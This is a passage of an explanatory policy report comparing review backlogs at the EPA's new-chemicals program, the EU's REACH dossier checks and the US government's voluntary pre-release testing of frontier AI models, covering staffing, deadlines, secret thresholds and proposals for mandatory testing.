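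Companies have a reason to agree to pause the review, because if the EPA had to decide on day 90 with too little information, it would issue an order against the chemical. A company that expects such an order may prefer to wait, though it might not consider the choice voluntary. Pausing the review presumably also means the EPA doesn't have to refund the fee.

Current counts of the queue differ because they measure different things. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond gives 571 open submissions on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. That appears to be the EPA's total for everything under review, including exemption applications and notices that are not yet late. The EPA's total was 539 in August 2025, so the decline in 2026 followed a larger increase.

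The industry measures the age of full notices in calendar days. The American Chemistry Council's *New Chemicals Analysis* found 446 open on May 28, 2026, of which 409 were more than 90 days old and 307 were more than a year old. Another page from the council gives 453 open and 416 more than 90 days old for the same date, but the difference is too small to matter.

Some of the late cases that the council describes as pending at the EPA are waiting for the company. Of the 427 notices open in August 2025, the EPA was waiting for information on 61 and for the company to sign an order on 72. A company that hasn't signed may be slow, or it may think the terms are unreasonable, so the figures don't show who is responsible. The industry's calendar count is a better guide to the length of the wait, because hardly any of these notices would count as backlog on the EPA's own clock, which allows suspensions.

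Dividing the number of open notices by the number that arrive each year suggests that notices stay open for more than two years on average. In *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, Prero, Culleen and colleagues see signs of improvement in the newest cases. The EPA decided 18 notices that it had received in the same fiscal year, and these took less than six months on average. But a notice received and decided within one fiscal year can't have taken more than 12 months, so this average necessarily excludes the slow cases.

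### Data that arrive late

Each notice takes so long partly because the EPA often has to assess it more than once, which it calls rework. The detergent company might learn in month three that the EPA's model predicts harm to fish, and respond with measurements showing that its treatment plant removes most of the chemical. The engineers then have to redo their estimate of releases, and the exposure and risk assessors have to redo the work that depended on it.

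In the first half of fiscal 2025, the EPA completed 80 reworked assessments and 178 first assessments of notices and exemption applications, so rework made up nearly a third of the total. EPA staff studied 94 reworked cases and found that a single case may be reassessed several times, which adds months. Other companies wait longer too, because an assessor who is redoing one case can't start another.

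As an environmental group told GAO, companies could prevent some rework by sending complete data at the start. But they don't always know what the EPA needs. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 12 wanted clearer requirements, and one said Canada gave applicants a more complete list. EPA officials had told GAO that they lacked the staff to review chemicals and write full guidance at the same time. Poor guidance leads to incomplete notices, which take up time that staff might have spent improving the guidance.

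The EPA offers meetings before a company files, but 14 of the 19 manufacturers had not asked for one. Eight of those said they already had the experience or had hired consultants who did. In December 2024 the EPA adopted rules meant to reduce rework. They also extended informal suspensions from 15 to 30 days, which makes it easier to wait for late data.

### A lighter route for small quantities

A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption. This is a shorter approval process, in which the EPA has 30 days to decide and must still determine that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk. The exemption covers only the company that applied. Applications for this and similar exemptions make up more than half of all filings.

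A limit on volume reduces exposure, but a small quantity of a very toxic or persistent chemical can still do harm. The 2024 rules therefore exclude PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and some other substances that persist and build up in living things. The EPA's strictness has also varied. It denied none of the 309 exemption applications it completed in fiscal 2019, but 119 of the 304 it completed in 2022.

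This route also developed a backlog. In March 2025 the EPA assigned a dedicated team to 79 waiting applications. The team grouped similar cases, and specialists in each discipline moved them through review. According to the EPA (2025), it completed 106 risk assessments in two months, which raised the monthly average from 15 to 53, and the number of late applications fell by more than 23%.

The EPA said it did this with existing resources, and its monthly tables suggest that some of them may have come from work on full notices. Assessments of full notices averaged about 16 a month from October to March, then fell to 11 in April, 7 in May and 6 in June. Exemption assessments also dropped to 2 in June, after the push, before recovering to 23 in July. A few months of data can't prove that the team took time from full notices. Grouping similar chemicals probably did save some work, but 53 a month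 was a short-term pace.

### What each side blames

The chemical industry says slow reviews drive investment and new products abroad. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays, 11 said the process had hurt relations with customers and 4 said it had harmed innovation. GAO did not verify these accounts, and the group was too small to represent the industry. The EPA's tables offer some support for the industry's claim. Companies must tell the agency when they begin making or importing a reviewed chemical, and they sent 289 such notices in fiscal 2017 but 124 in 2024. Fees or a shortage of promising chemicals could also explain part of that fall.

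The industry's better argument is about safety. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace. The national inventory lists more than 86,000 chemicals, most of which the EPA has never evaluated for serious risks, and buyers can go on using many of these while a replacement waits for review. If the industry groups are right, delay harms the public as well as the applicant, but nobody can be sure that a particular new chemical is safer until someone has reviewed it.

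Environmental groups worry more about weak findings than slow ones. One told GAO that speed was the wrong measure because Congress wanted chemicals thoroughly evaluated before sale. Environmental and labor groups have challenged the 2024 rules in court, arguing that the EPA withholds information the public is entitled to and that some persistent chemicals can still get a fast review. In August 2026, two groups sued over the EPA's approval of two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

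The two sides also disagree about restrictions. The American Chemistry Council says the EPA often imposes them without a clear scientific reason. A Senate discussion draft would introduce a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating risks. Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) warns that this could hinder action against harmful chemicals. The threshold might shorten the queue, because the EPA would have fewer orders to write, but it would also give manufacturers more of the benefit of the doubt. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress put off amending the law before the midterm elections and extended the EPA's authority to collect fees only until December 11.

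Auditors have concentrated on staff, systems and management. The EPA's toxics office had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. GAO criticized the office for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep staff. In 2025, GAO found that the New Chemicals Division did not follow seven of 13 recommended management practices. One manufacturer spent six weeks dealing with errors in the online filing system before its 90-day review could begin. The EPA agreed with GAO's recommendations, but Michal Freedhoff, who then led its chemical safety office, replied that even robust plans would be useless without resources, according to Manufacturing Dive.

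Total staffing can't fully explain the changes in the queue, because the toxics office had about 300 employees both in 2018, shortly before the queue shrank, and in 2022, when it was growing. How the EPA used its staff may matter more. In October 2020, it reorganized and moved about 15% of its new-chemical reviewers to work on chemicals already in use, and the queue began to grow again over the following year. Extra money has not yet brought a clear recovery. The annual budget for chemical review rose to $82.8 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024, but the EPA completed only 145 and 216 notices in those years. New assessors need long training, so some of the benefit may come later.

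### Risk reports that waited to be read

The EPA also fell behind on reviewing warnings about chemicals. Companies must tell the agency when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. In October 2025, the EPA announced that a special team had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 of these reports (Bergeson, 2025, *EPA Announces Clearance Of Backlog Of Chemical Risk Notifications*). The team marked 920 of them, almost a third, as high interest and sent them to staff across the agency.

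"High interest" does not mean that the EPA confirmed a danger. The agency automatically posts reports online unless they are confidential, so outsiders could have read many of them. But EPA staff who could have used a report, such as someone assessing a similar new chemical, might not have known it existed. The team's job was mainly to sort the reports and send them to the right people, so clearing the backlog did not mean that the EPA had investigated each risk.

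No trade group publishes a running count of these delays like the one the American Chemistry Council publishes for premanufacture notices. A company that has reported a risk has met its legal duty and may be content to hear nothing more. The EPA has since begun sorting new reports as they arrive and sending staff weekly automated emails about those relevant to their work. The emails should help reports reach the right people, but staff still need time to read them.

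## Chemicals in the European Union, where a sample of dossiers is checked

A company can start selling a new chemical in the European Union about three weeks after it files the safety data, without waiting for a finding like the EPA's. The wait is short because the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) examines the content of most filings later or not at all. By the end of 2025 it had checked 23.5% of them, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). Most of the filings it checks lack something the law requires.

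### From safety data to a registration number

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, applies to companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year. If the American detergent maker wanted to sell 200 tonnes a year in Europe, it would have to collect data on the substance's physical properties, its toxicity to people and wildlife, and how people are exposed to it. It would then assess the risks itself, recommend precautions and file the results as a registration dossier. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it jointly, and one lead company files the shared test results for the group.

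The company doesn't have to run every standard test. It can omit one for a reason the law accepts (data waiving) or use results from a similar substance (read-across). Both save money and spare laboratory animals, but a company that simply wants to avoid a test can also cite either one in its dossier.

Companies already selling chemicals when REACH began had staged deadlines to register them, the last in May 2018. The legislature expected a rush before each deadline, so Article 20 (in the text at REACH Online) gave ECHA until three months after a deadline to process dossiers that arrived in the two months before it.

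### Completeness and compliance

ECHA first checks only that a dossier is complete, meaning that the company has supplied every required element. A dossier is compliant if its content is adequate. For example, a detergent dossier that contains a study of toxicity to fish can be complete even if the laboratory tested the wrong substance. An expert has to read the study to discover the error.

For years ECHA left the completeness check to software. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020), a report for the German Environment Agency, concludes that this let in dossiers without meaningful information. ECHA added manual checks in 2016, after a decision by its Board of Appeal, which hears challenges to the agency's decisions.

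ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) describes what staff now look for. A company can no longer enter "not available" as the chemical's name, or submit an unfilled template as its description of the manufacturing process. If it omits a test as technically impossible, it must name the method it tried and the property of the substance that prevented testing. Companies can check a dossier with ECHA's software before filing, but passing that check no longer guarantees acceptance.

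If a dossier is incomplete, ECHA tells the company what is missing, sets a deadline and checks again. If it is still incomplete, ECHA can refuse to issue a registration number, without which the company can't legally sell the substance. This is a strong sanction, but ECHA couldn't use it well until after the first two registration deadlines. Those deadlines covered the chemicals sold in the largest quantities and many already known to be hazardous, so the dossiers for these chemicals got a weaker check than later ones.

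Manual checks also apply when a company updates an old dossier. But if staff find during such a check that the original was incomplete, the registration number stays valid. Führ and colleagues argue that ECHA already has the power to withdraw the number under general principles of EU law, though they would prefer the legislature to say so explicitly.

### How many dossiers ECHA has checked

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band for compliance. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers* (2019) reports that member states unanimously agreed to raise the minimum to 20%. The change became law in April 2020, by which time companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers.

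The higher minimum did not require four times as many checks. ECHA checked 286 registrations in 2018 (Food Packaging Forum, 2019), conducted 301 checks in 2023 (JD Supra, 2024) and completed 190 full checks in 2025. The annual number has not risen much, but each check now involves more work because many of the earlier checks covered only part of a dossier.

ECHA met the target partly because it counts every registration that a check covers. Its 301 checks in 2023 covered more than 1,750 registrations, or about six each, because several companies often rely on the same data. ECHA had evaluated 1,952 registrations by the end of 2017, according to Food Packaging Forum (2018), and about 15,000 six years later. A few hundred checks a year could not have added that many if each counted as one registration.

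Counting this way is reasonable for shared test results, since a flaw in them affects every company that uses them. It is less reasonable for information each company must supply about its own version of the substance, such as its composition, because a registration may count as checked even if nobody looked at that information.

Führ and colleagues cite an estimate that one full-time employee can complete five compliance checks a year. At that rate, completing 300 checks in a year takes 60 people. If every check covered six registrations, examining all 90,000 dossiers once would take 15,000 checks and about 3,000 years of staff time. It would take longer if fewer companies share data on low-volume chemicals, which seems likely.

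### What the checks found

Through 2017, ECHA found that 69% of the 1,350 dossiers it evaluated in the highest tonnage band failed at least one data requirement, as did 77% of 430 dossiers in the band below. The rate was about 75% in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 the agency drafted demands for more data after about 89% of its checks (240 of 271), according to CIRS Group's *2020 compliance check results*. In 2021 it needed more data for 93% of the dossiers it fully checked, according to Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*. The Commission said in 2019 that about one-third of checked dossiers fell short, which is hard to reconcile with ECHA's counts.

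These rates don't show what share of all dossiers is deficient, because ECHA looks for dossiers likely to have gaps. The rise could mean that dossiers got worse, that ECHA got better at finding deficient ones, or that fuller checks found more problems.

The missing data often concern serious hazards, including damage to unborn children, genetic mutations and long-term harm to aquatic life. Common causes are poorly justified read-across, poorly justified data waiving, and vague legal requirements, such as a duty to investigate further if the company's own risk assessment indicates a need. By 2019, compliance checks had led ECHA to identify 52 substances as possible candidates for an EU-wide hazard classification, so at least some of the missing data seem to have mattered for safety.

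Checking dossiers can't identify companies that never register. Inspectors found that 32% of imported mixtures did not meet registration obligations, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026).

### The German study

German authorities tried to measure dossier quality across whole tonnage bands. They screened 1,932 dossiers for substances sold in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year (Springer, 2015, *Availability of health and environmental data for high tonnage chemicals under REACH*). Reviewers followed decision trees based on the legal requirements and spent less than an hour on each dossier, compared with about 400 hours per check at ECHA, where each employee averages five checks a year. The German project employed three people for a year (Eisenträger, 2015, *Results from the German REACH-Compliance Project*).

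In an hour, a reviewer can see whether a dossier contains a standard study but usually can't tell whether a company had a good reason to leave one out. The authorities therefore classed many cases of read-across and data waiving as "complex" and planned to return to them.

In a later phase, *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) examined substances sold in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. The researchers screened 2,053 dossiers and, in 500 of them, checked more closely the reasons companies gave for not supplying standard tests. They looked at eight topics, such as reproductive toxicity and breakdown in the environment, and at estimates of environmental exposure. On average, 45% of the entries on a topic complied, 24% did not, and 31% remained too complex to decide. The share that did not comply ranged from 9% to 46% across topics.

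A 24% failure rate per entry is compatible with ECHA's finding that about three-quarters of dossiers have a gap. If each of eight entries had an independent 24% chance of failing, 1 − 0.76⁸, or 89%, of dossiers would have at least one failure. The real share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in careless companies' dossiers, though the undecided entries could raise it.

VCI (2015), the German chemical industry association, published a detailed reply to the first phase while the authorities were still analyzing the complex cases. Cefic, its European counterpart, responded to the results with a statement in October 2018, listed in Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* (2018).

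Companies have grounds to dispute the label "non-compliant." Brüning (2018), in *Data quality of human health data in registrations*, cautions that the German method differed from ECHA's legal compliance check, so a failed entry did not establish that the company had broken the law. Nor does a missing study show that a chemical is dangerous. But the German study left nearly a third of entries undecided instead of counting them as failures, and ECHA's own reviewers, who had far more time per dossier, also found widespread gaps. The exact percentages are open to dispute, but it is hard to argue that poor dossiers are rare.

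### Choosing by tonnage, concern and group

ECHA has concentrated its checks on chemicals sold in large quantities. Between 2009 and 2019 it fully checked 20.5% of substances in the highest tonnage band, 18% in the next, 4% of those between 10 and 100 tonnes, and 1% of those below 10. Tonnage is easy to observe but only a rough guide to risk.

From 2012 to 2014, ECHA also used software to find obvious gaps in particular parts of dossiers. Each check took little work, but Führ and colleagues say the approach was too narrow to reduce non-compliance much. The agency later focused on eight kinds of information that matter most for identifying hazards.

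The European Commission (2019) announced a plan for ECHA to screen every dossier submitted before the 2018 deadline and check at least 30% of substances for compliance, choosing those with hazardous properties or unresolved concerns. ECHA aimed to reach that share by 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and by 2027 for the rest. In 2020 it screened 1,900 substances to help decide which to examine in detail, and opened compliance checks on 258.

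ECHA increasingly handles chemicals with similar structures as a group. If one member harms reproduction, for example, the agency can ask for data on its relatives or consider restricting them together. Grouping also makes it harder for a company to replace a restricted chemical with an untested close relative. According to ECHA (2022), the agency assigned substances to one of three pools: more data, risk management or no further action. It had reached a conclusion on all the low-tonnage substances that resembled high-tonnage ones it had screened.

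Grouping lets a limited number of experts cover thousands of substances that would otherwise get no attention. But it assumes that chemicals with similar structures have similar effects. Companies make the same assumption when they use read-across, and ECHA often finds that they have justified it badly. The risk is greater when the agency uses similarity to put a substance in the pool for no further action than when it uses similarity to decide what to test next.

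Führ and colleagues suggest adding some random selection, so that makers of low-priority chemicals know that they too could face a check.

### Corrections while sales continue

A compliance check takes 461 days on average, according to an estimate cited by Führ and colleagues. ECHA drafts a decision, the company comments, and member states can propose changes. This process, which is separate from the scientific evaluation, uses more than a quarter of ECHA's resources for compliance checks. Companies appeal only about 3% of the decisions.

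The company then gets time to produce the missing data. About three-quarters of companies meet the deadline, and another 13% produce the data only after national authorities step in.

Other companies send a new argument for not running the test. ECHA used to respond to some of these by sending the national authority an informal "statement of non-compliance" and asking it to impose sanctions. The Board of Appeal ruled that ECHA needs a formal decision if it has to assess substantial new information, according to an article ECHA published on the board's cases. This protects companies from an informal verdict, but it means one missing study can require two rounds of review. CIRS Group's summary of ECHA's 2026 report lists a backlog in this follow-up work.

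The company can keep selling the chemical while ECHA seeks the missing data. Supplying the data fully remedies the violation, even though the company has meanwhile avoided costs that its law-abiding competitors paid. If the missing study costs €500,000 and ECHA obtains it five years late, the delay is worth about €108,000 to the company at 5% interest. If ECHA never checks the dossier, the company saves the full €500,000. More checks would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because a company caught without the study normally has to pay only for the study it already owed.

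Bad publicity could further penalize companies that break the law, but ECHA blacks out company names in the decisions it publishes. Führ and colleagues propose naming companies in severe cases, such as apparent deliberate deception. They note that withholding names can also harm companies that obeyed the law, because outsiders may wrongly suspect them.

A dossier that was adequate when filed can also go out of date. Food Packaging Forum (2021) reported a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system to ensure updates and 18% were in breach of their duty to make them. Late updates were still a problem in ECHA's 2026 report, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). Führ and colleagues propose requiring companies to confirm electronically that their data are still accurate, which would at least make someone check the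 data.

### The revision that the Commission dropped

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. The revision was partly meant to improve dossiers, according to a Council of the European Union document. In September 2025, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the quality of its proposals, rejected a draft. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced on April 27, 2026, that the Commission would not issue a proposal.

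Roswall said the industry needed legal certainty. European chemical companies were also struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition, according to The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*. Industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). In July, the Council of the European Union (2026) sent Parliament's environment committee the text of a separate regulation that covers ECHA and also amends parts of REACH.

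The Commission now plans to simplify REACH through committees of member-state representatives and to improve enforcement at borders and in shops, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. Substantial changes can be made through these committees, as when the share of dossiers to be checked was raised from 5% to 20%. It is less clear that the same route could give ECHA an explicit power to withdraw registration numbers, which Führ and colleagues wanted the legislature to write into REACH.

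## Government testing of AI models before release

The US office that tests new AI models has no equivalent of ECHA's power to refuse a company a registration number. Developers give it access voluntarily, its results are not binding, and its budget has been about $15 million a year. It also has far fewer products to examine than any of the regulators compared so far.

The office opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration gave it a mandate centered on national security and foreign competition, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes the president's preferred term for AI.

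### What the testers do with a model

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the two older agreements continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the first agreements. The agreements also allow tests after release, so the center may have tested fewer than 40 models before release.

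The center focuses on whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write attack software, testers learn that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the software.

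A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions around it, known as scaffolding, so testers run the questions with several setups to see what it can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, according to IFP, a think tank that has estimated what the center needs. A model may have solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was flawed, and testers can't detect either from the score alone.

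Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings. The developer then decides what to do with the results.

### A classified threshold and a 30-day window

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second arrangement, led by the Treasury and the security agencies. The text published by the White House requires them to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next.

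Under the order, government access therefore ends before the model goes to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but President Trump declined to sign it because of concerns about stifling innovation. He signed the order less than two weeks later, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change was the reduction to 30 days. The same work now needs more staff, since what ten people could finish in 90 days takes thirty people to finish in 30.

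A secret threshold also makes overload hard to see. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could expand or narrow the scope of its review without public notice. If the testers fell behind, officials could raise the threshold so that fewer models qualified. No backlog would appear, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had raised the threshold to reduce the workload or because they had soundly judged the excluded models harmless.

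### What is known of the August framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics are also secret. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

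Some details of the plan came out after officials met with more than ten AI companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts "open" models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear whether the framework was final.

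The exemption saves the testers work, but it excludes open models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can recall them afterward. The center examines some of them after release, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its reports can warn users.

### Voluntary in form

The order does not allow its framework to be used as a license, but the government has other ways to restrict models. In mid-June the Commerce Department's export-control office issued an order that led Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies can't realistically refuse if the White House sees a national security risk.

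Five Democratic senators complained about shifting, improvised instructions and asked what standards the White House was using. A developer facing such instructions can't tell how long a review will take or what would satisfy the reviewers. A published approval regime would at least set a time limit and criteria for the review.

The testers seem to have had little influence on these decisions. The center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended mostly on a contest among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More testing capacity would not have changed that. As with the CFTC's event contracts, a problem of authority can be mistaken for having too much to review.

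### American testers first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got access. One official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, whose director acknowledged that it did not have access.

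The US government may reasonably want to fix its own systems before telling anyone else how a new model could attack them, but the request lets the smaller American testing office go first. If the American testers use all 30 days and the developer then releases on schedule, the British testers get no time. If the developer waits for both, the review takes twice as long as it would if the two offices tested at the same time.

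The harm could be large because the British institute has found problems that the American center apparently did not. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with finding none. Some American findings may be classified, so this comparison probably understates the center's work.

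### Money, people and turnover

For fiscal 2026 the center had $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered 2025 and 2026, so that money may already have run out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave the center's annual allocation as $10 million in November, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

Several proposals would increase it:

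| Proposal | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Ceiling in a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' estimate for an enlarged center | $67–155 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million |

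The administration's figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out and showed how capable models had become at cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* adds $155–275 million in setup costs, partly for secure computing facilities. Both think tanks favor a larger center, and their estimates cover much more than testing new American models.

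The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center, according to Transformer. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including support, then adds 10% for other overhead and 18% of the new total for contracts and computing. As a rough estimate of the American center's staff, $15 million would pay for about 33 people at those rates, and $10 million for about 22. The 2027 request appears to include 25 more full-time-equivalent staff, according to NIST.

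The government's AI testing center may find it as hard to keep staff as to hire them. The White House removed one director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the move would address coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think it could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear it could lead the center to soften its findings.

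In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16, so the halt was not complete. The center has also continued to issue general guidance. But without regular reports on American models, outsiders cannot check whether its tests are becoming less thorough, as researchers did with patent examinations.

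### How many models there are to test

Accounts of the period from spring to September 2026 include six frontier releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 series and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, then Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, then Mythos 5.1. Some went only to selected partners at first, but the order's 30-day window is meant to come before such releases.

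The total depends on what counts as a model. The six releases contained at least eight models, because Fable 5 came out alongside Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 was a series. Mythos 5.1 has the version number of an update, but version numbers are a poor guide to risk. Testing only whole-number versions would have missed GPT-5.5, which was a large step in cyber capability by IFP's account, and GPT-5.6, which worried officials enough that they controlled access to it customer by customer.

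Six releases from two companies in about six months works out to six a year for each company. The United States has roughly five frontier developers, so if the others release at the same pace, the total is about 30 a year. This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because it leaves out smaller updates and releases that drew little attention. Under Little's law, the number of models under test at once is the release rate multiplied by the length of the testing window. The other two rates in the table illustrate the effect of faster release schedules.

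| Releases a year | Basis | Under test at once, at 30 days each | Staff hours per release, if all 33 people only test | Staff hours per release, if testing gets a quarter of their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rough estimate from 2026 | 2.5 | 2,300 | 570 |
| 52 | Illustration, one a week | 4.3 | 1,330 | 330 |
| 156 | Illustration, three a week | 12.8 | 440 | 110 |

The last column is more realistic because the center also builds tests, studies foreign models, writes standards and advises other agencies. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped center, monitoring the field and running evaluations account for about a quarter of the budget for the main lines of work.

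At 30 releases, the center could still give each one more than five times the 104 hours that the FDA spends on a typical 510(k), though far less than the 2,077 hours it spends on a high-risk device. At 156 releases, each would get about as many hours as a 510(k), although AI models are much harder to understand than a 510(k) device such as a bone screw. The center therefore has too few staff for careful testing, but it does not yet face anything like the number of filings that the CFTC receives. Releases may also cluster, because developers want to avoid falling behind one another. If three launch in the same fortnight, the center cannot use the hours its staff had free in a quiet month before.

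### Which failures would carry over

The problem that would carry over most directly to AI models is that the time for review can run out before the review is finished. The order allows testers at most 30 days, and nothing in it stops a developer from releasing a model on day 31 with the test half finished. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer could also give testers only ten days. In either case, customers would see no difference between that model and a fully tested one.

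An office that wants something to report by the deadline is more likely to respond by testing less thoroughly. Testers could run the automated questions and skip the slow parts, such as trying other setups and reading the model's reasoning. That would probably bias the results toward finding models safe, because a weak setup makes a model look less capable than it is, just as a short patent search makes an invention look newer than it is. The bias is not certain, because a hurried tester might also mistake a lucky guess for skill and overrate the model.

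Testers short of time may also rely on a predecessor's results. If Mythos 5 had passed a set of tests, they might check only what had changed in Mythos 5.1. This risks the same drift as a chain of predicates, and a developer could produce ten generations of a model in the time a device maker takes to produce one. There is no public evidence that the center does this. It also has less reason than the FDA to rely on earlier results, because it can keep its automated tests and run all of them on every version, comparing each with the original as well as with the version before it.

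Testers can reasonably review many variants of a model together for some purposes. Suppose a company sells one underlying model in two versions, one with strict safeguards for the public and one with looser safeguards for security firms. A test with the safeguards removed shows what both could do. But testers have to examine each set of safeguards separately, since a user who gets past the weaker set has the full capability. They would also need to retest when the company changes a safeguard, which it can do without renaming the model. A single review can cover products with quite different risks, as with an exchange's template for event contracts.

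### Letting the developer ship or letting the government block

On the day of the order, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would make testing mandatory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed each provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, the center would evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could ship the model if the center missed its deadline. In the terms used for other products, this is a notification regime in which a product may be sold if the regulator does not respond.

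Khan mainly objects that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the center could keep up with testing. An administration that disliked testing could weaken the requirement by cutting the center's staff, without changing the law. As a backstop, the plan would hold developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had gone through testing. Khan observes that OpenAI states this as a principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. Liability is also weak protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

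There is still a good case for OpenAI's approach. The law would require developers to hand over their models, which nothing requires now. The government would learn about new models before their release, even if it could only warn hospitals and banks to prepare. An underfunded office also could not keep a useful model off the market for months, as the EPA has done with new chemicals.

Anthropic published its own plan eight days later. Under the plan, the government would test models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and it could block or reverse the release of those that fail. That power would give developers a reason to build models that pass.

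A law could let the government block models that fail its tests and still leave open what happens to a model whose test is late. If untested models could go on sale, overload would weaken Anthropic's approach in the same way as OpenAI's, except for models tested in time. If untested models had to wait, overload would create a queue, and a new model could be out of date before it was tested. Developers would press for quick decisions, with the risks that some of the drug studies found.

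Making developers wait for the center's tests before release would, however, give them a strong interest in keeping it well staffed. Device makers agreed to pay for FDA reviewers partly because they could not sell anything without them. Developers have some of this interest even under lighter rules, since OpenAI has already asked policymakers to put more money into the center, according to ABC News. But a company whose launch depended on the center would probably press harder.

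Both approaches need tests that do not yet exist. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure either loss of control (when people can no longer direct or stop a system) or progress toward AI that improves itself. A tester with the power to block a release would have to decide what counts as failing, and a developer would have good grounds to challenge a refusal based on a disputed method. Immature tests are less of a problem under OpenAI's weaker rule, because a mistaken result harms the developer less.

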